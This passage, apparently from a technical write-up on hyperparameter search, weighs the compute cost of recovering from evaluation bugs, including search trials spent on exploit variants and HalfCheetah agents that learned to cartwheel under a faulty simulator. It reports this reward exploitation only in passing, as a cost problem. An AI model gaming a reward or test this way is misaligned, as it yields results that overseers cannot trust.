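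Re-scoring also can't recover the trials that an adaptive search wasted on a bug. If 120 of the 200 candidates were variations on an exploit, the search tried only 80 others. The best of 80 random candidates leads the average by about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for the best of 200. Replacing the 120 wasted trials would take 1,260 GPU-hours, which may be too much for a gain of that size.

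A fault in the training environment takes the most computation to correct. The HalfCheetah random search used 300 episodes per configuration, so retraining 200 configurations would take 60,000 episodes. Testing 200 saved agents for five episodes each in a repaired simulator would take only 1,000, but it would measure how well agents that had learned to cartwheel cope with new rules. To find out which settings are best for learning to run, the developer would have to retrain the agents.
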